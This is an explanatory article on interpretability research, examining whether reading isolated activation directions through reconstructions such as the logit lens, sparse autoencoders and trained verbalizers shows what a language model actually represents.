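# Reading isolated activation directions: does the result show what a model represents?

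## What is a readout of an isolated direction?

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, called vectors, computes with them, and converts the result back into text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these vectors to work out what a model is computing. Researchers often take a single vector from inside a model that they believe stands for a concept like "cat" or "deception", and turn it into something a person can read, such as a list of words, a label, or a short description. This procedure is called a *readout*. The function that performs it is called the *reader*, and it can be anything from one matrix to a whole language model.

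The reader often gets the vector by itself. In ordinary use, a model never computes such a vector alone, only sums in which the vector is at most one part. So when a reader outputs "cat", the word may describe something the model represents or be a by-product of a very unusual input.

### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one vector, the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. By the last layer, it holds a prediction of the next token, which a fixed matrix, the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, converts into one score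 for every token in the vocabulary. The value of the residual stream at one layer for one token is an *activation*, written $h$ below, and typically has a few thousand coordinates.

Most readouts rest on the hope that directions mean something to a human reader, since single coordinates usually don't. A *direction* is a vector that researchers take to stand for one concept, whatever its length. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current form of this idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The intuition appeared earlier in work on word vectors from 2013, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender.

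A companion hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from this hypothesis. If it is true, an activation is a sum of many directions that interfere slightly with one another.

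The evidence that networks represent features as directions is mixed. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because success with one concept in one model does not guarantee success with another. Results also depend on the choice of concept. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white, but 99% at telling "mine" from "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

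### Where the directions come from

The simplest recipe is a difference in means. Researchers collect one set of prompts $D_+$ in which a concept is present and another set $D_-$ in which it is absent, record the activation at a fixed layer and position for each, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

The result is a *concept vector*. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, at least on average, so what remains depends on the contrast set. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made vectors for 50 words by recording a model's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average activation for other randomly chosen words. Each vector therefore captures what distinguishes one word from others in the same request. For a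 yes-or-no concept, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts the prompts by the label the model predicted, rather than the correct one, to capture the model's own judgement.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

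The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, $z$ holds the amount of each column (mostly zeros), and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that the SAE always adds. Each column is the *decoder direction* of one feature. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Someone who decodes only the bridge feature's column therefore keeps one term of a sum that may have hundreds, and drops the constant and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

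Directions can also come from comparing two models. Feed the same text $x$ to a base model and to a copy that someone has trained further (*finetuned*), and subtract:

$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$$

The effect of the text largely cancels, and what remains reflects the finetuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) put this and related methods into one scheme of comparing the models, extracting a few directions, and decoding each into a ranked list of tokens. They also extract directions from the difference between the two models' weights, which involves no text.

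### Readers, and one direction followed through

The *logit lens* applies the model's own last step (normalisation, then multiplication by $W_U$) to a vector from an earlier layer and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that this assumes a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the end. The *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee and colleagues avoids this assumption by first multiplying the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer.

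*Patchscopes* puts the vector into a running model in place of a word in a prompt and takes the model's continuation as the reading. A *trained verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe vectors in free text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one model describes an activation and another has to rebuild it from the description.

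Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give an example that covers both extracting a direction and describing it. The finetuned model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned a preference for cats by training only on number sequences. They ran it and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged over the samples. Then they multiplied the average difference by a constant and inserted it at the end of a Patchscopes prompt made of arbitrary tokens in the pattern "word → word".

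The most likely continuation, at about 95%, was an arrow, presumably because the model was continuing the format of the prompt. "Cat" came fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth, each with no more than about 1% of the probability. The cat words are still striking, because neither the web text nor the finetuning data was about cats, but a person had to pick them out of the list.

In this study a language model, GPT-5, did the picking. It received the token lists together with examples of *steering*, in which the researchers add the direction to a model's activations while it writes. In one example, the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". GPT-5 concluded that the finetuning was for "cat- and pet-centered content", and a grader with access to the true objective gave the answer 5 out of 5. This good result can't be credited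 to the isolated reading alone, because GPT-5 could also draw on the steered examples, where the direction acted as part of complete activations.

### The data manifold

The *data manifold* is the region of activation space that real inputs produce. Mathematicians use "manifold" for smooth curves and surfaces of any dimension, but the word is looser here because nobody knows the region's exact shape. As a result, it can be unclear whether a vector is *off-manifold*, or outside the region.

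In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a steering vector to an activation almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they can produce form a set of separate points, and a steered activation almost surely falls between them. This holds for difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. The theorem is correct, but on its own it settles little, because a tiny random change to a real activation would almost surely have the same effect. Their search for prompts that reproduce steered activations in three open-weight models is more informative here. The remaining difference was well above zero.

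It is therefore useful to call a vector off-manifold if it is far from every activation that real inputs produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) illustrates how even a point between two ordinary activations can be off-manifold. The activations it examines, for a numerical quantity running from 300 to 700, lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one part of the curve to another leaves the curve and pushes the model's predictions "off the data manifold", while steering along the curve keeps them much closer to the target.

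A steered activation is an ordinary activation with a direction added to it. An isolated direction is only the added part, so it is presumably further than a steered activation from what the model normally produces, though how much further would have to be measured.

### What the reader was trained on

"Off-manifold" describes a vector's relation to the model under study. People often confuse this with the vector's relation to the distribution of vectors a trained reader learned on, but the two differ in several ways.

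In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and gave it activations from Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model with heavy further training on code. The NLA reconstructed these activations so badly that it was no longer usable. They were whole activations from the coding model's normal use, so they were on-manifold for that model, but they were unlike the activations the NLA was trained on.

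The difference between two models' activations is a vector that neither model ever computes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think such differences are also likely to be outside the NLA's training distribution, because they lack the component that all of a model's activations share. The same researchers trained the NLA further on differences, some of them from models finetuned to conceal a secret word. On similar models held out from that training, the rate at which the NLA named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The further training brings difference vectors into the NLA's training distribution, but Qwen would still never compute one. Success of this kind shows that the NLA has learned to decode isolated vectors, but not whether the model treats them in the same way.

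Readers that get no special training still depend on how their components were trained. The unembedding matrix was trained on final-layer activations, and Patchscopes uses a model trained on text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a plain copy of the model as their verbalizer, and it produced nonsense. They attributed this to the copy never having received a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding. Their input was a complete, real activation, so a vector can be on the manifold and still be unlike the inputs a reader was trained on.

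### Three claims a reading may support

Suppose a reader outputs "cat" for some direction. This could mean that the direction carries information about cats, that the model uses it for cats, or only that the reader associates it with cats. Each conclusion needs different evidence. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives tests for the first two.

For information, the test is a *probe*: a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the activations. If it succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the activations carry information about the property. Formally, the mutual information

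$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

is high, meaning that knowing the activation $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Z$. This has an awkward consequence for isolated directions. A single fixed vector has zero mutual information with anything, because a constant cannot reduce uncertainty. As Harding puts it, "individual messages are only informative relative to a decoding scheme". So the claim that a direction carries information about cats has to be about many activations: how far each one extends along the direction should predict whether the text concerns cats. Templeton and colleagues ran a check of this sort on the bridge feature and three others, with a language model scoring roughly a thousand activations of each. Where a feature was strongly active, the text fitted its label. They had more difficulty establishing the converse, that a feature is active whenever its concept appears.

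An activation can contain information that does not affect the model's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues remove the information and check whether performance suffers. Harding also asks that the intervention leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is difficult because the same numbers carry many properties. Steering is a more popular test, but it gives weaker evidence about ordinary use because it shows how the model responds to a state that, Mishra and colleagues argue, no prompt produces. Removal can have the same problem, since the altered activation may also be one that no text produces.

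Accounts differ on how much use is enough. Harding defines use relative to one task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this reduces explanatory power, since a representation ought to help explain behaviour across all the tasks where the concept is relevant.

The tests for information and for use can identify different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that best detects it. In its example, the representations of "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe can still separate them perfectly if the probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the representation of "happy". A reader given the detecting vector may therefore be interpreting a vector that the model never writes into its residual stream.

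A readout most directly supports the claim that the reader associates the direction with the concept. Even this claim needs a control, because the reader might output the word for almost anything. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the readings for each of their finetuned models mentioned the other models' secret words. "Book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in the readings for all the models, so the high scores on those two words mean little.

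Either of the stronger claims is harder to support than association. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared readers with a baseline given only the input text. On factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer and the baseline both averaged 64% accuracy, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. In further controlled tests, the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. These problems arose with genuine activations, so isolation is not their only source.

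Isolating a direction makes the problem harder to detect. Harding also holds that an activation represents its input only if it could misrepresent it. A reading of an ordinary activation can be wrong in this way, and we can check it against the input text. An isolated direction has no input text, so there is nothing for it to misrepresent and nothing to check the reading against.

For the cat direction, the list with "cat" in fifth place is evidence of association. Evidence about use comes from a different experiment, in which Minder and colleagues removed the average differences from the activations of finetuned models. The models then performed worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text. That experiment involved no reader, so it doesn't show whether "cat" is the right name for what they removed.

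## How far does an isolated direction lie from the activations a model produces?

Suppose a piece of text involves some concept, and $v$ is the direction for that concept. The activation that the model computes is then a sum:

$$h = \mu + a\,v + r$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all activations at that layer, $a$ is the amount of the concept, and $r$ is everything else particular to this token, namely the other active features and whatever the features don't capture. A reader given only $v$ receives neither $\mu$ nor $r$, and $v$ usually has the wrong length too.

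### What isolation removes

The mean activation is large in many models. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculated an average activation for each common token, and then the mean of those averages. At layer 13 of Gemma-2, halfway through the network, this mean had a length of 94.5, and the average for a single token lay about 65.5 from it. At GPT-2's last layer, the two figures were 379 and 115. A few "rogue" coordinates contribute heavily to the mean. They are one or two orders of magnitude larger than the median coordinate and take nearly the same value whatever the token, so they carry little information about the text.

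The size of the mean varies a lot between models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains each coordinate's standard deviation. The ratio was about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and below 1 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 ratio is not directly comparable with the GPT-2 figures above, because Simon and colleagues normalised each activation first and measured the spread of single activations, which is wider than the spread of averages.

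When inputs resemble one another, their activations can consist mostly of a shared component. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that the mean of the activations for 169 combinations of demographic traits was 95.0% as long as the activations were on average. If all 169 are about equally long, a typical one points only about 18° away from the mean. Subtracting one average from another to make a concept vector cancels this shared component.

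Of these losses, the length matters least. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that activations concentrate in a thin shell, which means they have similar lengths and differ mainly in direction. Multiplying an isolated direction $v$ by a constant $c$ easily gives it the usual length. This doesn't restore $\mu$ or $r$, because $c\,v$ is still on the line through the origin along $v$, and in general neither $\mu$ nor $r$ is on that line.

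### Mahalanobis distance

To say how unusual a vector is, we need a distance that takes account of how activations vary. A gap of 3 units means little along an axis where activations routinely differ by 3, and a lot along an axis where they hardly differ at all. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) makes this argument against ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which treats all directions alike, and uses the *Mahalanobis distance* instead:

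$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's gap from the mean by its standard deviation, and then combining the results with Pythagoras's theorem.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations with mean (8, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 3 on the second. The concept direction is (0, 1).

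| Vector | Length | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction alone, (0, 1) | 1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Rescaled to the length of the mean, (0, 8) | 8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Mean plus 3 units of the concept, (8, 3) | 8.5 | 3 | 1 |

For the rescaled direction, the distance is $\sqrt{(8/1)^2 + (8/3)^2} \approx 8.4$. Rescaling gave the direction a normal length but moved it slightly further from the mean. Nearly all of the distance comes from the missing 8 on the first axis, which has nothing to do with the concept. The vector in the last row contains a good deal of the concept, yet its distance from the mean is quite ordinary.

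A typical activation's distance grows with the number of dimensions, because each coordinate adds about 1 to the squared distance. In Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 coordinates, the typical distance is about 48. The distance of an isolated direction can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the distances of real activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

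Second, a covariance matrix with thousands of rows is hard to estimate. *In-Distribution Steering* first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data varies most. This is reasonable for steering, where the rest of the activation is still present, but it could make an isolated direction look closer to the activations than it is. In the example, PCA down to one dimension would keep the second axis, and the bare direction (0, 1) would then seem to be a third of a unit from the mean. The rogue coordinates are large but nearly constant, so PCA might discard them.

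### Steering vectors in a sparse autoencoder

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied what happens when a reader receives such a vector. Their main example was a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They made it from 290 pairs of multiple-choice prompts for Gemma 2 2B, each pair having one prompt with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer. They then passed the vector through a public SAE with 16,384 features, trained on activations from the same layer, to see which features the vector contained.

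They found two reasons why the result was misleading. The first is that the vector is unlike the SAE's training data. It was much shorter than the activations they measured on 200,000 tokens of general text. To see whether this mattered, they also gave the SAE a vector of zeros. A zero vector contains no concepts, so any features it activates must come from the constants in the SAE's encoder. Feature 4888 had the highest activation in both cases, at 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. Feature 15603 was second, at 36.34 and 35.94. Four of the top five features were the same.

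Six more steering vectors, including ones for sycophancy and refusal, had the same two strongest features. Naming each vector after its strongest feature would have given all seven the same name.

The mean explains why. An SAE feature computes a score from the activation and is active only if the score is high enough. The score has a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the text:

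$$w_i\cdot h + b_i \;=\; \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu + b_i}_{\text{constant}} \;+\; \underbrace{w_i\cdot(h-\mu)}_{\text{depends on the text}}$$

During training, the SAE learns a bias $b_i$ that roughly cancels $w_i\cdot\mu$. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along feature 4888, so its bias is large and positive (86.20). By this formula the zero vector should score exactly the bias, and Mayne and colleagues don't explain the small gap between 86.20 and 89.06. The corrigibility vector is a difference between activations, so it contains no $\mu$ for the bias to cancel. Rescaling the vector changes the score to $c\,(w_i\cdot v) + b_i$ but doesn't change the bias.

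The second reason is that a difference between two activations can contain negative amounts of some features, but an SAE can only output amounts of zero or more. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The SAE's output makes all such features seem irrelevant, and they can also make other features seem relevant. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, but the SAE gave it 0.00 for the steering vector. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but the SAE gave it a positive amount because it points in nearly the opposite direction from 14004 (their cosine similarity is −0.82). For every behaviour, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two sets of prompts had negative amounts.

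These experiments used one SAE at one layer of one small model. The SAE was also trained mostly on activations from the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, while the steering vectors came from the tuned version. That mismatch can't explain the result of the zero-vector test, which involves no activations.

Mayne and colleagues also raise the more basic possibility that a vector has no single correct interpretation apart from the activation it is added to. For example, adding a vector to one activation might increase feature 3517, while adding it to another might reduce feature 14004, and the model might behave differently in the two cases. They did not test this. As a practical fix, they proposed running the SAE on the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results. Every input is then an ordinary activation, and the result can include negative feature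 amounts, but it also includes the SAE's errors from both runs.

### What later work has added

Simon and colleagues connected the same constant term to another problem, *dead features*, which never activate on any input. The biases are zero before training, so if $w_i\cdot\mu$ is very negative, no input can bring the score above zero and the feature is dead from the start. The ratio $\gamma$ predicted how many features would be dead at initialisation across 454 combinations of model and layer, with a rank correlation of 0.82 or 0.89 depending on how the features died. Subtracting the mean from every activation beforehand reduced the share of dead features from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3.

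Their experiments were about dead features, but removing the mean $\mu$ from the SAE's training activations should help with steering vectors too. The SAE's biases then don't have to cancel $\mu$, so a vector without $\mu$ is no longer unusual in that respect. It would still lack the other active features. The size of the effect presumably depends on $\gamma$, which tends to be less extreme in language models than in protein models.

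Subtracting the mean can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* tests whether the activations for demographic groups are related to one another as survey data would predict. Subtracting the mean raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 over all groups together, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, changed the SAE to suit the vectors. They matched each activation from a positive dataset with its nearest neighbour in a negative one, subtracted, and trained a small SAE of 16 features on the differences. They left out the usual centring and the decoder's constant, so that each difference had to be a sum of the learned directions alone. Difference vectors are then within the SAE's training distribution. Training on differences should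 also ease the problem with signs, because the SAE can learn a separate direction for "less of this". To name each direction, the researchers added it to the model's activations and had a language model compare the outputs with unsteered ones, rather than reading the direction in isolation.

### Activation plateaus

Another way to study the region around real activations is to move one gradually away from its starting point and record how the model's output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small toward random directions while keeping their length constant. The predicted next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat stretch an *activation plateau*.

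Heimersheim and Mendel then repeated the experiment from random starting points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output had no plateau around these points and began to change immediately. By construction, the random points are about as far from the mean in Mahalanobis distance as real activations are, yet the model responds differently around them, so real activations must have some structure that the mean and covariance miss. Heimersheim and Mendel are careful about what that structure might be, and allow that the result may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

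Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between the activations of different prompts and found large regions, or plateaus, in which the output hardly changes. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size. Dissimilar prompts fall in different regions. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus further. Freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention blocks did not. Some pairs of prompts had no plateau between them, and the output changed steadily from one to the other.

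The rotation has a useful connection to isolated directions. Rotating an activation $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ toward a direction gives

$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h \;+\; \sin\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, \hat v_\perp$$

where $\hat v_\perp$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to $h$, scaled to length 1. At 90° the first term is zero, and all that remains is the direction at the activation's usual length. In other words, a rescaled isolated direction is what we get by rotating until nothing of the original activation is left.

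Steering stops far short of the isolated direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "The other day I met someone who". Rotating the activation 30° toward a "poverty" direction made the model continue with a person too poor to buy food. The rotated activation is a sum in which the original activation keeps 87% of its weight.

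### Sensitive directions and the corrected baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel also asked whether some directions affect the output more than others. They pushed an activation either toward another real activation or toward a random point with matching mean and covariance. The push toward a real activation changed the output sooner, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of its own features.

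Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from the original activation to a target is $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, so moving along it removes the original activation while adding the target. They replaced it with the difference between two other activations, which leaves the original out. On about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, these directions changed the output less than the old ones, and the gap between real and random directions nearly vanished. Heimersheim has since noted in the first report that he is less confident in its result.

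SAE features also stood out less against the new random baseline. Features from some kinds of SAE affected the output more than the baseline did, and features from others affected it less. They all had a larger effect than directions chosen uniformly at random, but that is a weak standard because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The correction matters for isolated directions because it shows that removing the original activation has its own effect. Giving a model an isolated direction removes the original activation completely, so a large change in the output may come from that removal, regardless of what the direction represents.

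The most recent experiments avoid this problem by comparing directions with mixtures of the same directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far they had to rotate an activation toward each of two directions, and toward blends of the two, before the output changed by a set amount. They fitted the results with a curve:

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{t_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{s_2}{t_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

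Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the amounts of each direction in the blend at the point where the output changes, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If $p = 2$, the model treats blends like the original directions. If $p$ is greater than 2, blends need a stronger push to change the output, so the original directions have a special status.

The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions made from contrasting prompts and 2.19 for the most active SAE features. Three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired activations, all gave values near 2. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models. The effect is small, however, since at $p = 2.3$ an even blend has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take it as evidence that models protect their features from interference, but they also mention another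 explanation, that the network moves activations that are slightly off the manifold back onto it.

These results give some support to the idea that concept vectors pick out something the model treats as a unit. But every test pushed a real activation part of the way toward a direction, so none of them shows that the model would still treat the direction as a unit without the activation.

### Problems with the idea of a manifold

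Researchers know the manifold only through samples. Even 2 million activations are sparse in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If a sample has no activations near some vector, that may be because no text produces one there, or because the sample didn't include the text that does.

The measured distance also depends on the text used for comparison. Adler and colleagues used statistics from one collection of text to predict the average activations of tokens in another. For GPT-2 on web text, the similarity between predicted and actual averages was 0.91 with statistics from web text and 0.83 with statistics from books published before 1919. A passage in a rare language or a page of corrupted characters could produce an activation far from the mean of any standard sample. That activation would still be on the manifold, since a real input produced it, so a large distance from the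 mean doesn't show that the model could never produce an activation.

Curved sets cause the opposite error. If activations for the days of the week are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, where there are no activations. A normal distribution fitted to these activations still has the centre as its most typical point, with a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every real activation has a distance of about 1.4. *The Shape of Beliefs* found that, for numbers, steering along the curve gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same for concepts like weekdays.

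Some researchers avoid specifying the manifold's shape. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats the manifold as a hypothesis and assumes that a model's abilities decline as steering moves an activation away from it, at a rate that depends on whether the direction runs along the manifold or cuts across it. This assumption is sensible, but we can't use it to determine whether a given vector is too far away. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from SAE features and checks whether they have plateaus like real ones. This more practical test would also work for an isolated direction, and it requires no map of the manifold.

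### Why distance does not settle whether a reading is wrong

Even a perfect measure of how far an isolated direction lies from real activations would not show whether a reading of it is wrong, because that depends on how the reader uses the missing parts of the activation. If the reader is a matrix $W$, then $W(\mu + v) = W\mu + Wv$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $v$ is the direction. The direction therefore contributes the same scores alone as it does inside an activation, however far away it is. An SAE encoder has biases and a threshold, so for feature 4888 leaving out the mean completely changed the reading.

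The distance may also come mostly from coordinates unrelated to the concept, like the first axis in the worked example or the rogue coordinates in real models. Their absence would not affect a reader that ignores them.

A small distance doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Suppose we add the mean back to the corrigibility vector, so that the SAE receives a fairly ordinary activation. If feature 14004 is inactive at the mean, its value will still be 0.00, because the value can't go below zero. The reading would miss the vector's strong negative component along that feature.

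## When does the missing context change the reading?

Let $g$ be a reader, $h$ an ordinary activation and $v$ a direction. In context, the contribution of $v$ is the change it makes to the reader's output, $g(h+v) - g(h)$. The isolated reading is $g(v)$. Whether we can learn about one from the other depends on the form of $g$.

### Affine and nonlinear readers

If the reader is a single matrix, a direction contributes the same scores alone as it does inside an activation. The same holds for an affine reader, which also adds a fixed vector, $g(h) = Wh + b$, because $h$ and $b$ cancel:

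$$g(h+v) - g(h) = W(h+v) + b - Wh - b = Wv$$

The isolated reading is $Wv + b$, but we can remove the constant by subtracting the reading of the zero vector, $g(0) = b$.

Affine readers are also the only continuous readers with this property. Suppose the contribution of every $v$ is the same for all $h$. Then it is the same as at $h = 0$, so

$$g(h+v) - g(h) = g(v) - g(0)$$

If every direction $v$ contributes the same amount to the output of a reader $g$ in every context $h$, then $g(h+v) - g(h) = g(v) - g(0)$. With $f(h) = g(h) - g(0)$, this becomes $f(h+v) = f(h) + f(v)$. A continuous function with this property is multiplication by a matrix, so $g$ is multiplication by a matrix plus a constant. For any other continuous reader, some direction's contribution varies with the context.

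For a smooth nonlinear reader, we can approximate the contribution of a small $v$ to output $i$ with a Taylor expansion:

$$g_i(h+v) - g_i(h) \approx J_i(h)\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H_i(h)\,v$$

Here $J_i(h)$ is a row of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of the reader's slopes at $h$, and $H_i(h)$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. Moving from $h$ to a nearby activation $h+u$ changes the contribution of $v$ by about $u^\top H_i(h)\,v$. For an affine reader, this change is zero.

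Isolating $v$ means choosing $u = -h$, a shift as large as the activation itself. The approximation may be useless over that distance, so the slopes near real activations may be no help in predicting how the reader behaves near the origin.

### The logit lens and its normalization

The logit lens is affine except for the normalization applied before the unembedding matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, who used that matrix to decode each layer of GPT-2 and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer.

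As *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes, Llama and Qwen models divide the vector by its scale and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Pythia models also subtract the mean of the coordinates. The weights and the subtraction are linear operations, so we can fold them into the unembedding matrix, as Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, do. That leaves one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$, and the only nonlinear step is the division:

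$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad z_t(h) = w_t\cdot N(h)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $z_t$ is the token's score, apart from a constant in some models.

Let $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$ be the direction of the activation. Adding a small $v$ changes the length of $h$ by about $\hat h\cdot v$, so

$$N(h+v) - N(h) \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\Bigl(v - \hat h\,(\hat h\cdot v)\Bigr)$$

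The subtracted vector is the part of $v$ that lies along $h$. That part only makes the activation longer or shorter, and the division cancels any change in length. For token $t$, the change in score in context and the isolated score are

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\Bigl(w_t\cdot v - (\hat h\cdot v)(w_t\cdot\hat h)\Bigr), \qquad z_t(v) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert v\rVert}\,w_t\cdot v$$

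The factors in front are the same for every token, so they don't affect the order. The two rankings are identical if $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, or if the activation gives all tokens the same score. If $v$ points partly along $h$, tokens that already score highly in context gain less than the isolated reading suggests.

For example, take $h = (8, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and two tokens with $w_{\text{dog}} = (2, 1)$ and $w_{\text{cat}} = (0, 2)$. In isolation, "dog" ranks first, since $w\cdot v$ is 2.0 for "dog" and 1.6 for "cat". In context, we subtract $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ for "dog" and nothing for "cat", which leaves 0.8 and 1.6. Adding the direction therefore raises "cat" about twice as much as "dog". If $v$ is parallel to $h$, adding it changes nothing, but the isolated reading is identical to the reading of $h$.

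This applies when we rank tokens by how much their scores change. If we instead rank them by their total scores after adding $v$, the division doesn't affect the ranking, because every token has the same divisor.

The correction is probably small for most directions, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Subtracting one mean from another also removes most of the component that all activations share. But the correction is proportional to a token's existing score, so it is largest for the tokens the model was already about to predict.

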